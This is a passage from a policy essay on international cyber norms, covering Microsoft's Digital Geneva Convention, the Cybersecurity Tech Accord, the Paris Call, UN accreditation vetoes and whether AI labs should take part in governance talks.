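No government is known to have submitted a draft of the Digital Geneva Convention to the UN or invited other states to negotiate one. Hurel and Lobato, in *Unpacking Cyber Norms* (2018), reported that governments pointed to the many initiatives already under way and struggled to see what a convention would add. By November 2018, according to Gorwa and Peez, Microsoft's Brad Smith was calling it a "long-term aspiration". That month France launched the Paris Call, which Microsoft had helped to shape.

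The convention probably had no natural sponsor. As Broeders and van den Berg explain in their introduction, Western governments had resisted Russia's proposals for a treaty because they held that existing international law was enough. The states most likely to sympathise with Microsoft were therefore wary of any treaty, and those that did want one had a different treaty in mind. Microsoft also had little to offer a government in return for giving up the software flaws it kept secret, whereas a rival state could have offered to give up its own.

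The Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *Year 8 Report*, published in 2026, warns against a new UN treaty on the security of information technology. The treaty's backers are Russia, China, North Korea and Iran, and they too argue that only binding obligations will work. The industry group, which Microsoft organised, objects to the treaty's contents, which it expects to give governments sweeping powers over the internet and data flows. This objection is consistent with what Smith wanted in 2017, but it shows the risk companies take when they call for a binding treaty that governments will negotiate without them.

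### The Cybersecurity Tech Accord

Companies could carry out the other half of Smith's plan without governments' permission. Microsoft had published papers on norms in 2015 and 2016. According to War on the Rocks, some officials asked why the 2015 paper covered only states' behaviour, and critics of the 2016 paper, which also covered industry, asked why Microsoft was making the case alone. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord partly answered both complaints, because it concerns what companies themselves will do and 33 other companies signed it with Microsoft in April 2018.

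Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Backs Industrywide Cybersecurity Pledge* (2018) names many of the first signatories. They included the chip designer ARM, equipment makers such as Cisco, Dell and HP, the telecoms company Telefónica and several antivirus firms. Facebook joined too. They made four commitments:

- **Stronger defence.** They will try to protect all users and customers from cyberattacks, whoever the attacker is and whatever the motive.
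- **No offence.** They will not help governments launch cyberattacks "against innocent citizens and enterprises", and will protect their products from tampering.
- **Capacity building.** They will give users, customers and developers information and tools with which to protect themselves.
- **Collective response.** They will work with one another and with researchers to share information about threats and disclose vulnerabilities.

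The second and fourth commitments partly mirror what Smith had asked of states, but companies gave up much less. Security firms already sold defence, and many already shared information about threats. Only the promises to refuse governments' requests for help, and to defend customers even against the company's own government, could require a company to give up something it might otherwise want.

Apple, Google's parent company Alphabet and Amazon, which together control most of the world's smartphone software and much of its cloud computing, did not sign. Gorwa and Peez counted 110 member companies in July 2019, none of them from China, Russia or Israel. Membership passed 140 in 2020 and has grown slowly since, to more than 150. North American companies make up 60% of the members.

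In March 2023 the group added principles on cyber mercenaries, which are companies that sell hacking tools or break into systems for paying clients, often governments. Signatories promised to counter these firms' use of their products and to look for ways to shrink the market. This promise was more pointed than the original ones because it identified an opponent. It also served the signatories' interests, since the mercenaries make their money by exploiting flaws in the signatories' products.

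### Eight years of results

The *Year 8 Report* describes the group's recent work under its four commitments. On defence, the group published a three-part series of blog posts about AI agents. On offence, it attended a conference of the Pall Mall Process, a British and French effort to restrain the trade in hacking tools, and answered two consultations. It also called on more governments to help fund the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme, the global catalogue of known flaws, which has relied heavily on American money. It asked wealthy countries to align their security regulations, and held events in New York, Davos and San Francisco.

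Some of this is useful, since defenders everywhere could lose a common list of flaws if the American money stopped. But these are the activities of a trade association. Under "no offense", the group gives no example of a signatory refusing to help a government. It does praise Anthropic's Project Glasswing, in which more than 40 companies, including Cisco and Microsoft, use an Anthropic model to find and fix flaws, but the Accord did not bring that project about.

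The group itself cites a Ukrainian study that found little evidence that countries which signed the Pall Mall code had changed their behaviour, and a forecast that the market for cyber mercenaries will triple by 2033. It also publishes an annual "thermometer" of conflict online, on which 100°C marks extensive cyber warfare. The 2026 reading was 95°C, lower than in 2025. The group believes things have got worse, and a footnote attributes the drop to a change in the scale.

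Eggenschwiler makes the best case for the Accord's record. Her Oxford thesis examines nine organisations that promote norms, using documents, observation and interviews with experts. She rejects the charge that signatories merely issued statements. In 2019, for example, the group pledged that every member would adopt a policy for receiving vulnerability reports, and it publicly tracked their progress. This is the Accord's strongest achievement, because outsiders can check whether a company has such a policy.

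She also judges Microsoft's wider campaign a success, largely because it produced many proposals and gained access to senior officials. As evidence of its impact, she cites a 2020 survey in which 75% of respondents trusted Microsoft with their data, compared with 69% for Google and 41% for Facebook. She concedes that the campaign may not have caused this. Even if it did, that trust benefits Microsoft and doesn't show that governments hacked any less.

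### Why a software company took up diplomacy

Political scientists use the term "norm entrepreneur" for an actor that tries to persuade others to adopt a new standard of behaviour. In the usual account, the entrepreneur first wins over some states, which then press others to follow, until governments comply without thinking much about it. The classic norm entrepreneurs are campaigners, such as human rights groups, and they have often targeted companies.

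Hurel and Lobato studied Microsoft's white papers, blog posts and speeches to see how it promotes norms. A company that promotes norms usually starts with its own conduct and then tries to bring its competitors along. Microsoft did this, but it also tried to change how states behave, and it set up a diplomacy team and adopted the language of diplomats. Hurel and Lobato call it a "quasi-diplomatic" entity. They do not claim that it succeeded, and by their account the Digital Geneva Convention never got beyond the first stage, in which a norm entrepreneur is still trying to win supporters.

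Gorwa and Peez trace Microsoft's motive to 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed that the company had been the first to join PRISM, a programme through which the NSA obtained users' data. The NSA did not have unlimited access, but the news was damaging for a company that advertised privacy. In December 2013 Microsoft joined other companies in demanding limits on surveillance, and Smith compared government snooping to malware. Once Microsoft had accepted a stricter standard for itself, it had an interest in getting competitors to accept it too. Smith gave some support to this reading when he said he wanted to "create a floor" and prevent a race to the bottom.

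The dates fit the existing theory, but the evidence is one company's history, and a company that only wanted fewer attacks on its customers might have done much the same.

Gorwa and Peez could better test whether companies signed for publicity by looking at the other signatories. They searched for a press release from each of the 110 companies and found only 40. Smaller companies were keen to be seen beside Microsoft. Avast, a Czech antivirus firm, announced that it had joined "tech giants". European members were much more likely to issue a release than American ones (62% against 24%). Facebook, Cisco, Dell and Oracle issued none, which is odd if they signed for publicity. They may have believed in the principles, or signed because doing so required almost nothing of them.

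Microsoft answers the charge of self-interest by saying that what is good for its shareholders is, in this case, also right. The two often do coincide. When the NSA reports a flaw in Windows, for example, both Microsoft's shareholders and a hospital running Windows gain. Hurel and Lobato's 2020 chapter in the same book, based on documents, observation and four interviews, makes the related point that a company can seek profit and promote a norm at once. A commercial motive is therefore a poor reason to dismiss the proposal, though it does raise the question of what the companies will do when the norm conflicts with profit.

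### "Innocent citizens and enterprises"

The Accord gives signatories a lot of discretion when that happens. It does not define "innocent", and governments rarely describe the people they hack that way. Gorwa and Peez point out that the promise leaves companies free to help one state attack another state's government. The promise also doesn't cover data that a company hands over under a court order, although an intelligence agency can often learn the same things from that data as it would from breaking in.

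The promise to protect products against tampering during their development and distribution is the stronger half of the commitment, and critics of the word "innocent" tend to overlook it. If an intelligence agency asked a signatory to hide spyware in a software update so that it could read a foreign weapons engineer's laptop, the company could argue that the engineer is not innocent. It would have more trouble with the tampering clause, which contains no exception for customers who are not innocent. The clause also addresses a practice the NSA had used when it intercepted Cisco's routers in the post, altered their software and sent them on to foreign buyers. Cisco maintained that it had not known.

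Signatories did not agree on what they had signed. In their press releases, some described the Accord as a way to fight cybercrime, others called it an alliance, and one compared it to NATO's promise of collective defence. Gorwa and Peez conclude that the norms were neither shared nor understood, but they acknowledge that looser terms made it easier to recruit companies. Norms that start out vague also sometimes become firmer.

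### Nobody checks

The Accord has no inspector, complaints procedure or penalty. Gorwa and Peez contrast it with the Global Network Initiative, whose member technology companies promise to protect privacy and free expression and are examined by independent assessors every two years. The Initiative also includes civil society groups. Only companies belong to the Accord, and they promised only to report publicly on their own progress. openDemocracy's *Microsoft's Tech Accord* (2018) described the Accord as a step towards self-regulation and called for close monitoring.

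The promise not to help governments with cyberattacks would be hard to check. A government that wanted a company's help would ask in secret, and the law might forbid the company to reveal the request. Outsiders could not tell a company that had always refused from one that had always agreed. Smith's attribution body would not have solved this, because identifying the state that launched an attack does not reveal who helped it.

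Some signatories of the Accord have publicly known contracts with the US military. In October 2018, six months after signing, Microsoft said it would keep supplying technology to the US military. The next month it won a $480 million army contract for augmented-reality headsets. In 2022 the Pentagon chose Microsoft and Oracle, another signatory, as two of four suppliers for cloud services worth up to $9 billion.

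Smith openly defended this work, arguing that the people who defend the country should have the best technology, that Microsoft could influence how the military used AI only by staying involved, and that employees who objected could ask to work on something else. None of these contracts is for hacking, so none plainly breaks the Accord. But a military can run its cyber operations on the same kind of cloud service as its payroll, and the Accord leaves open whether supplying that service counts as help. Smith's original slogan of zero percent offence suggested a much stricter standard than a company with the Pentagon as a customer could easily meet.

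### How neutral can a company be?

In *Digital Switzerlands*, Eichensehr (2019) separates two claims in Smith's phrase, that technology companies are the equals of the countries that regulate them and that they are in some sense neutral. She describes companies, users and governments as a triangle in which any two can side against the third. A company may protect its users from a government, or a government may protect users from a company.

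*Digital Switzerlands* warns that neutrality can also harm users, because a company that wants to stay on good terms with every government may do nothing when one of them attacks its users. Eichensehr also asks whether companies that compare themselves to sovereigns should accept the duties that public law imposes on governments. Companies lack democratic features (a user in Brazil, for example, can vote against the Brazilian government but has no vote at Microsoft), and Eichensehr asks whether this makes their power illegitimate.

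Microsoft's actions have made it less neutral. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Microsoft helped Ukraine defend its networks and move government data abroad, and it suspended new sales in Russia. Most of its customers probably approved. Switzerland, Microsoft's model of neutrality, also adopted the European Union's sanctions. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord now describes its work as "pushing back against authoritarian visions for cyberspace". This may be the right policy, but a Russian or Chinese official would not consider it neutral.

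An American company also has to obey American law. One of Hurel and Lobato's interviewees said that some Latin American governments had distrusted Microsoft for this reason. To reassure such customers, Microsoft opened centres where officials can inspect its products' source code. The researchers were told that nobody in one country's government had ever asked to look. Its officials may have trusted Microsoft, or lacked staff who could understand the code.

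### The same offer from an AI lab

Smith asked governments to give up weapons that Microsoft did not claim to have. If the NSA had agreed to report every flaw, Windows would have become safer and Microsoft would not have had to stop selling anything. Microsoft could easily promise zero percent offence because its main business was office software, and attacks on its customers hurt that business.

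An AI lab could not make the offer on those terms. A model that can find flaws in Windows for Microsoft to fix can also find them for an attacker. To promise that nobody would use such a model for attack, a lab would have to weaken it, turn customers away or delay its release. Each would cost the lab money, and a competitor that had made no such promise could take its customers. Smith had tried to put the NSA in a similar position by asking it to report the flaws it found, when it could not be sure that its rivals would do the same.

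Selling to defenders first, as in Project Glasswing, partly solves the problem because it gives them time to fix flaws before others have an equally capable model. In mid-2026 the Tech Accord's secretariat expected others to have one in six to nine months. But this policy is not neutral, because somebody has to decide who counts as a defender. Smith's answer was to protect customers everywhere, but in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every customer who was not American.

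## The case for governments and companies negotiating together: the Paris Call and seats at the UN

US officials might have written a different order if they had known that Anthropic could not tell its foreign users from its American ones. Supporters of the multistakeholder view think such mistakes are likely wherever private companies have most of the knowledge and assets. They argue that governments that write rules alone will misjudge their effects, and that companies will carry out those rules late or badly.

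Some governments make the same argument. In July 2026, at the first substantive session of the Global Mechanism, Oman's delegate said that private parties can identify threats using information that governments do not always have, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism on Information and Communications* (2026). In 2019, for example, Microsoft disclosed that a group linked to Iran's government had targeted accounts associated with a US presidential campaign. New Zealand's delegate said at the same session that a small, isolated country cannot easily find such experts for itself.

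"Negotiating together" can mean very different things. At ICANN, the body that coordinates the internet's domain names, companies, engineers and users develop policy, and governments advise the board through a committee. At the International Labour Organization, each country sends two delegates from its government, one from its employers and one from its workers. All four can vote on a new treaty, although only governments can ratify it. In the UN's talks on cyber security, an admitted company may speak briefly and submit papers but cannot vote. Most of the companies and campaigners in the cyber debate are asking only for this kind of access.

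### The Paris Call

France's president, Emmanuel Macron, issued the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace in November 2018. The French foreign ministry was the main driver of the project. All signatories, public and private, accept the same nine principles:

1. Protect individuals and infrastructure.
2. Protect the internet itself.
3. Defend elections against interference.
4. Defend intellectual property against theft.
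5. Stop malicious software and practices from spreading.
6. Make digital products more secure throughout their lives.
7. Support good "cyber hygiene", such as installing updates.
8. Stop private parties from hacking back at their attackers.
9. Promote international norms.

The sixth and eighth principles are the most demanding for companies, since secure products cost money and a company under attack may badly want to retaliate. The fifth comes closest to calling for a sacrifice by governments. But none of the nine would make an intelligence agency report a software flaw to the manufacturer, the hardest demand in Microsoft's Digital Geneva Convention. This may help explain why dozens of governments signed the Paris Call although none would sponsor the convention.

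By February 2021, 79 states, 33 other public authorities, 374 civil society groups and 688 companies had signed the Paris Call (Lété 2021, *The Paris Call and Activating Global Cyber Norms*). By the end of that year, the signatories included about 80 states and more than 700 companies. Every member of the European Union had signed, but few African or Asian countries had. Russia and China did not sign, although the Chinese equipment maker Huawei did in 2019.

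The United States announced its support for the Paris Call, the best-known multistakeholder text on cyber security, on 10 November 2021, three years after its launch, but rejected much of the reasoning behind it. The State Department's spokesperson, Price (2021), wrote in *The United States Supports the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace* that it is "uniquely the role and responsibility of states" to develop norms of state behaviour, and that the decision did not change American policy.

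The Trump administration is not known to have renewed or withdrawn this support, but its general attitude is cooler. In January 2026 it ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations, including the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, where governments and companies coordinate help for countries building up their cyber defences.

There is very little evidence that the Paris Call has changed anyone's conduct. Signatories commit to responsible behaviour, but the principles are not law. Lété found that nobody monitored compliance or had a way to track trends in it. The German Marshall Fund published this assessment and produced it in partnership with Microsoft, so it is very unlikely to reflect hostility to the Call. Lété wanted a central office to assess signatories' compliance, and measurable goals for the Call's six working groups. The suggested measures included the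 annual growth in signatories and the number of meetings with UN negotiators. Both would measure how active the groups were, but not whether hacking had decreased.

Hungary and Poland both signed the Paris Call, which opposes the spread of malicious software, but officials in both countries have acknowledged that their governments bought Pegasus, a commercial spyware tool. Investigators have found it on the phones of Hungarian journalists and a Polish opposition politician. The two governments might reply that a lawful surveillance tool is not malicious, and the Paris Call has no body that could rule on this.

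Its supporters can more plausibly claim to have influenced the UN's procedures. In October 2020, 40 countries, most of them EU members, endorsed a French-led proposal for a permanent UN programme on cyber security. Lété thought the idea was in trouble because the United States and Russia had both put forward competing resolutions. Yet in 2025 states agreed on a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism. Technology companies had backed the French proposal partly because they hoped a permanent body would give them a regular place in the talks. The Global Mechanism can admit companies, but any one state can block their admission.

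### Is cyber policy a blueprint for AI?

In February 2025 the Paris Peace Forum, the organisation behind much of the Paris Call's recent work, argued that cyber policy could serve as a model for governing AI. Rice and Lindsey Curtet (2025) drew on five workshops and a survey of 50 people from 20 countries for *Forging Global Cooperation on AI Risks*, which they prepared for that month's AI summit in Paris. Microsoft and two security firms, Trend Micro and WithSecure, helped fund the work and contributed to it. Google took part through its security business. OpenAI and Anthropic were not among the contributors.

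Rice and Lindsey Curtet think cyber security is a closer parallel to AI than aviation, chemicals or nuclear power, because it changes as quickly as AI and has similar technical foundations. They count four achievements in two decades of cyber diplomacy: forums that build trust by working through consensus, agreement that international law applies online, a growing role for companies and other outsiders, and practical cooperation among the people who respond to attacks. They also acknowledge that the talks were slow, negotiators struggled to decide which threats mattered most, rules overlapped or conflicted, and nobody enforced them.

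Policymakers would begin with the use of AI for hacking and apply a five-step test. They would first ask whether a particular risk falls within the scope of an existing cyber security framework, and then whether that framework deals with it adequately. If it does not, they would identify the gaps, compare the cost of adapting the framework with that of creating a new one, and choose between the two. Diplomats could then save their limited time for severe risks that existing rules cannot be adapted to cover.

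This method depends on the premise that AI was "unlikely to fundamentally alter the core nature" of cyber risks in the short term. Attackers would strike faster and more often, and less skilled people would join them, but their aims, their targets and the damage they caused would stay much the same. The main evidence came from security teams at Google and OpenAI, who had found no new kinds of attack and reported that hackers were using the companies' models for routine work such as research and fixing code.

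The premise looked much weaker sixteen months later, when the US government was alarmed enough by Anthropic's newest models to have them withdrawn. Rice and Lindsey Curtet had allowed for this, warning that rapid progress could transform the threat and that AI systems acting on their own could make it hard to tell who had intended an attack, or whether anyone had. Even if the premise were right, attacks that merely arrive faster can badly harm organisations that take months to install a patch, as happened with WannaCry.

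The practical cooperation is the part of the blueprint most likely to survive the change. FIRST, an association of incident response teams, has 874 member teams in 118 countries. Such teams exchange warnings and countermeasures during an attack, often through informal channels. It matters little to this work whether a person or an AI model found the flaw. AI labs could join on much the same terms as software companies, before governments settle any question of principle.

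Another part of the blueprint might work even better for AI. Rice and Lindsey Curtet want more attention paid to the people who misuse models, and note that developers have traced some misuse to particular hacking groups before any harm occurred. Every request to a model that a lab hosts passes through computers the lab controls, whereas Microsoft cannot watch what most people do with a copy of Windows. But the developer of an open-weight model cannot see how people use it once they have downloaded it. Any policy that depended on developers' reports would therefore push careful criminals towards open-weight models.

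Those reports also raise a problem of independence. When Microsoft exposes a hacking group, it is mostly describing someone else's wrongdoing, whereas a lab that reports how much its model helped hackers is giving evidence about the safety of its own product. The lab might play down the danger to avoid restrictions, or exaggerate it to advertise the model's power. Rice and Lindsey Curtet are probably right that developers' disclosures are a prerequisite for governing misuse, but their own premise rested largely on what two developers had said about their own products, which shows the risk of relying on such disclosures.

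The lesson about including companies is harder to apply to frontier AI. Companies joined the cyber talks chiefly as owners of property under attack, and they wanted governments to stop attacking it. In talks on frontier AI, the labs would be the makers of the technology that governments were considering limiting. Rice and Lindsey Curtet briefly note that private involvement in cyber policy raises concerns about conflicts of interest, lobbying for self-regulation and the influence of rich countries. These concerns would be among the main difficulties in a negotiation over AI. They also observe that governments find it somewhat easier to discuss how people use a technology than whether to control innovation. A limit on the most capable models would be a control on innovation, and therefore harder to discuss.

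AI labs have more to bargain with than Microsoft had. A lab can delay a model, let inspectors in, or give government testers staff and computing power, and Anthropic has already offered some of these. In return, governments can offer contracts, electricity, chips and legal protection. If the purpose of a negotiation is to trade concessions, holding something dangerous makes AI labs better partners for governments than software companies were.

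### How one state can exclude a company

The UN's talks on cyber security can admit companies under the non-objection rule, which lets any one state block an organisation's accreditation. In 2026 organisations could apply between 7 and 30 April. The UN's secretariat then sent their names to every member state, and each applicant was accredited unless a state objected in writing by noon on 20 May.

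An objecting state may tell the chair its reasons, but it does not have to. The chair passes whatever she receives on to all members, then has up to three months of informal consultations to change the objectors' minds. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, she may propose admitting a rejected organisation only if there is consensus to do so. This gives the objecting state a second veto, and the organisation has no formal appeal.

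Companies had already faced this rule in the previous forum, the second Open-Ended Working Group. In 2022, states accredited 54 of the 86 organisations that applied under it, according to CADE's *Results of the accreditation of stakeholders to the OEWG 2021-2025 raises concerns*. Those turned away included Microsoft, the World Economic Forum, the think tank Chatham House, the CyberPeace Institute and FIRST. States also refused the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, an industry group that Microsoft had organised. The group said in *Industry Perspective Rejected* that governments would lose its members' knowledge of attackers' methods and of how technology was likely to change.

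Ukraine also used the rule. Alexandra Paulus, a researcher whose own think tank had been refused, told SC Media that Russia and Ukraine were behind most of the vetoes (*Major tech groups, nonprofits iced out of UN working group on cybersecurity*). Russia had mostly objected to American and other Western organizations, and Ukraine to organizations based in Russia or aligned with it. The Russian security company Kaspersky and two Russian academic institutes were among those excluded.

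Objections increased in 2026, but sources disagree on the number. Hakmeh and Kaspar (2026), in *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules*, counted 50 organisations blocked out of 92 applicants. Both writers are affiliated with organisations on the blocked list. The *EU Statement* (2026) from the European Union's diplomatic service, the EEAS, mentions 43 objections among 70 applicants, but the EU's delegate said 50 of 70 when she delivered it in New York.

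The figures of 43 and 50 differ because Russia alone objected to 43 organisations, while the total from all states was 50. Eight states objected to at least one organisation. The difference between 70 and 92 probably comes from organisations that already have consultative status with the UN's Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC). These can be accredited by a separate route, according to Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security*, while all others are subject to the non-objection rule. Both totals are right if 22 applicants had ECOSOC status. The 2022 figures show the same distinction, with 17 organisations with ECOSOC status admitted in addition to the 54.

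| | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants facing the non-objection rule | 86 | 70 |
| Refused | 32 | 50 |
| Share refused | 37% | 71% |
| Organisations with ECOSOC status | 17 | 22, if this explains the gap |

On this reading, the refusal rate almost doubled in four years. Hakmeh and Kaspar count every applicant, which gives a lower but still remarkable rate of 54% for 2026.

### Russia's reasons and its critics' replies

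In a statement to the working group on 6 December 2022, Russia said that it judged applicants by their professionalism, technical expertise and readiness for a "depoliticized dialogue", and that some supposedly independent experts were carrying out political orders. It gave the example of a Harvard research centre's ranking of countries' cyber capabilities, which it said portrayed Russia, without evidence, as an organiser of computer attacks. It also complained that other states were blocking organisations merely because of the country they came from.

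Russia's delegate took the same position in July 2026. He said all the organisations Russia had refused either blamed states for cyberattacks without foundation or spread propaganda about them. He added that the agreed rules gave every member the right to object, and asked why other states had also blocked Russian organisations.

Russia is right about the rules, which states accepted by consensus in 2025. Its political objection also has some merit, because when a security company names the state behind an attack, other governments may use the finding to justify sanctions, even though the company's evidence is often partly secret. But a rule that excludes anyone who attributes attacks would exclude many of the people who investigate them, and would let a government accused of hacking keep its accusers out of the talks. Russia also had a stake in the outcome, since it wants a new binding treaty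 that the Tech Accord opposes.

China's delegate made a more general argument, saying that companies and campaigners could meet in another room, where interested governments could listen and take home whatever they found useful. The official talks had to reach conclusions that every state could accept, the delegate argued, because only those would become global rules. This is a serious point, since the norms' main strength is that every UN member has accepted them. But states would still decide by consensus if Microsoft had four minutes to speak, so it is hard to see how its presence would weaken their agreement.

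The critics complained that Russia had objected wholesale, although states had promised to use their right to object "judiciously", and that it had given the organisations no proper explanation. They did not dispute the right itself, which Kiribati's delegate said was "not in question". Canada said there were more objections than in any recent UN discussion of cyber security. Mexico pointed out that some of the excluded organisations came from regions already underrepresented in the talks.

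Hakmeh and Kaspar argue that exclusion also hurts poorer governments more than rich ones, because rich governments can summon their own companies and pay for their own research. Exclusion similarly hurts small organisations more than large ones. Microsoft has a diplomacy team and can arrange to see ministers without the UN's help, which a small digital rights group in Peru probably cannot do. The rule is therefore a poor defence against corporate influence, because it does the least harm to the most influential companies.

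### Four minutes each

The organisations that were admitted had one dedicated session during the week-long July meeting. According to the United Nations transcript, fourteen had asked to speak and the chair allowed each four minutes, less than an hour in total. Most were non-profits such as ICANN, the Internet Society and the digital rights group Access Now. The few businesses included an Italian company that tests its clients' security by simulating attacks. Several speakers raised the effects of AI, but none represented a frontier AI lab.

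FIRST, Chatham House and the Moscow State Institute of International Relations all lost their places in 2022, but all three spoke in 2026. The Moscow institute, which trains Russian diplomats, used part of its time to argue that binding agreements would work better than voluntary norms. The Russian government holds the same position, so others, as well as Russia, have reason to question whom supposedly independent experts speak for.

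More than 30 organisations and experts, including Microsoft and the Tech Accord, protested against states' objections in Global Partners Digital's *Joint Multistakeholder Statement on the Objections to the Participation of Stakeholders* (2026). They asked states to object sparingly and give reasons. They also argued that an objection applies only to formal meetings, so excluded organisations may still take part in the Global Mechanism's two thematic groups, which are informal. Canada, Portugal, Colombia and Switzerland agreed.

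China was less accommodating. Its delegate said an informal meeting "is not a blank check" and that states should choose the topics before they choose the experts, according to the United Nations. The chair has since assembled a pool of experts and circulated questions for the thematic groups' December meeting, which will be the first real test of how much the excluded organisations have lost. These groups may suit technical experts better than a plenary, because delegates can discuss a specific problem and ask questions. But Hakmeh and Kaspar warn that advice has less effect once negotiators have settled on a text, and states negotiate and adopt the text outside these groups.

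### Companies in the UN's talks on AI

The UN's newer bodies on AI are more open to companies. The General Assembly created two in August 2025, an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel. The Dialogue first met in Geneva, back to back with the AI for Good summit, a large annual gathering that technology companies also attend. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, described Geneva in its invitation as a forum for governments, civil society and the private sector.

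States risked little by being open about who could speak at the Global Dialogue, however, because it does not negotiate binding rules. Its main product is a summary by its two co-chairs. The cyber talks are more restrictive partly because diplomats there argue over an agreed text, and wording that gets into it can remain for decades.

The scientific panel has 40 members, who serve as individuals. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and members must disclose conflicts of interest. A researcher from an AI lab can therefore serve, but not as the lab's representative. This should make the panel's findings easier to trust, but it also limits what the panel can learn, since a lab's employee may know about an unreleased model without being allowed to discuss it. If governments wanted the panel to review a limit on the computing used in training, as Stauffacher has proposed,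 they would need another way to get such information from the labs.

Leaders of AI companies have also spoken at the Security Council, the UN's most powerful body. In July 2023 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the Council that governments could not leave AI development to private companies alone and needed to be able to test the systems themselves. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, addressed the Council on 23 September 2026.

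The Security Council may invite anyone it considers competent to inform it, which partly explains why representatives of AI labs could attend. Because an invitation is a procedural matter, none of the five permanent members can veto it. Russia can therefore keep a software company out of a discussion of voluntary cyber norms more easily than it can keep the head of an AI lab out of the Council. But invited guests do not help draft the Council's resolutions, and a permanent member can veto any that result.

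The leading governments also disagree strongly on what the UN should do about AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to take central control of AI. China has said it wants the UN to be the main channel for AI governance, and in 2025 it proposed a new world organisation for cooperation on AI. The labs cannot settle this disagreement by offering better technical advice, because it is about how much authority the UN should have.

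Britain is trying a smaller group, the G20. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on keeping humans in control of AI. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British law on AI. Governments would agree on the compact, but companies would do much of the work of disclosing incidents and submitting to checks. Britain would therefore be wise to consult them on what they can measure and report, though it need not give them a veto over the text.

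### Should companies shape rules they must obey?

The obvious objection to giving AI labs a seat is that they would use it to weaken the rules. A lab could do this without lying, by emphasising the costs of a test and the uncertainty of its results, or by proposing a threshold that its next model would fall just below. It could also support strict rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow. Governments would struggle to answer on technical points, because the lab's own staff would often be the best-informed people in the negotiations.

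Governments have excluded an industry for this reason before. Under the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, states must protect their health policies from the tobacco industry's commercial interests. The negotiators decided that the industry's aims were incompatible with the treaty's, even though cigarette makers know a great deal about their product. The case for excluding AI labs is weaker, because governments want many of the benefits the labs sell, and regulators can get much of what they need to know about a new model only from its developer.

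Keeping labs out of formal talks would not end their influence. Anthropic has no seat at the UN, but it already deals directly with the US government over access to its models. Other countries learn about such conversations afterwards, if at all. When a company speaks in a public session, its arguments go on the record, where rivals, researchers and foreign governments can challenge them. This is a good reason to prefer open hearings to private lobbying, though the labs would probably do both.

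Which companies attend also matters. A lab that sells access to a closed model and a company that hosts open-weight models will disagree about whether governments should restrict the release of weights. Hearing both would help officials notice when a safety argument also serves a company's commercial interests. The two may still share an interest in avoiding costly rules. The International Labour Organization addresses a similar problem by giving workers as many votes as employers, but it is much less obvious who would fill the workers' role in AI.

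The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out gases that damage the ozone layer, divides the work in a way that AI negotiators could copy. Industry experts sit on its technical panels and help assess which substitutes are available and how soon factories could switch to them. Governments then decide on the limits, so negotiators can draw on the industry's knowledge without giving companies a vote. AI talks would lack one advantage the protocol had, though. Chemical companies such as DuPont could make money from the substitutes, but a lab that had to stop making its models more capable would have no obvious replacement to sell.

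## The case for treating AI companies as powers in their own right

Companies attend UN talks because governments let them in. Some writers think the leading AI labs no longer need an invitation, because they can decide who gets a technology that nearly every country wants. On this view, governments should post envoys to the labs, bargain with them and ask them to sign agreements.

Denmark has tried a mild version of treating technology companies as powers. In 2017 it appointed an ambassador to the technology industry, with an office in Silicon Valley. The first ambassador, Casper Klynge, left in 2020 to work for Microsoft. Foreign ministries seldom run the risk that an ambassador to another country will leave to work for its government.

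### Sovereignty over digital space

Ian Bremmer, a political scientist who runs the consultancy Eurasia Group, made the best-known version of the argument in 2021. In *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?*, he argues that a few technology firms exercise sovereignty over digital space because they created it, write its rules and own the infrastructure it runs on. He calls a world in which companies hold this kind of power "technopolar".

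His main example is what happened after rioters stormed the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Facebook and Twitter removed President Trump, and Amazon, Apple and Google dropped Parler, a social network the rioters had used. No government had told them to. Bremmer also writes that Microsoft, and not the NSA, first discovered the Russian hackers who had broken into US government agencies in 2020. (FireEye, another private company, actually found them first, which suits his argument just as well.)

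"Sovereignty" is a strong word for this. A sovereign has no legal superior, and Bremmer concedes that companies exist only because states' laws allow them to, and that their servers and staff are in places states control. He is really claiming that companies make important decisions governments used to make, and that governments have often been unable or unwilling to stop them.

In *The AI Power Paradox*, Bremmer and Suleyman (2023) extended the argument to AI. They wrote that outside China a handful of companies controlled what AI models could do, who had access to them and how people could use them. They argued that any agreement that left these companies out would fail, so the companies should attend AI summits and sign the agreements. Suleyman, who had co-founded DeepMind and was running another AI company, was one of the people who stood to gain a seat at these summits. But he and Bremmer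 would not give the companies the rights of states, which other countries recognise as acting for their citizens.

"The AI Power Paradox" (2023) also predicted that private businesses would largely determine AI's course for at least the next few years, "regardless of what policymakers in Brussels or Washington do". Less than three years later, the US government sent a letter that took Claude Fable 5 off the market. The prediction was too strong, although the government had no part in the decision to build the model.

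Bremmer revised his view in May 2025, in GZERO Media's *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*. He saw an increasingly technopolar United States, a China whose companies serve the Communist Party, and everyone else caught between them. None of the three futures he had sketched in 2021 had quite arrived. His most striking evidence came from the war in Ukraine, where Elon Musk's SpaceX kept the country online with its Starlink satellites in 2022, but Musk later refused to extend the service to Crimea for an attack on Russian ships.

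The revision weakens the original argument in one respect. Bremmer had described Musk and some other technology leaders as people who hoped to make governments obsolete. By 2025 he thought they were trying to capture the American state, partly because technologies such as AI cannot grow without its support. Musk spent nearly $300 million helping Trump win the 2024 election and then gained wide authority inside the government. If technology leaders need to capture a state to get their way, they are not much of a rival to it. Foreign diplomats who negotiated separately with such a company and its government might find that both represented the same interests.

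### What labs can do to governments now

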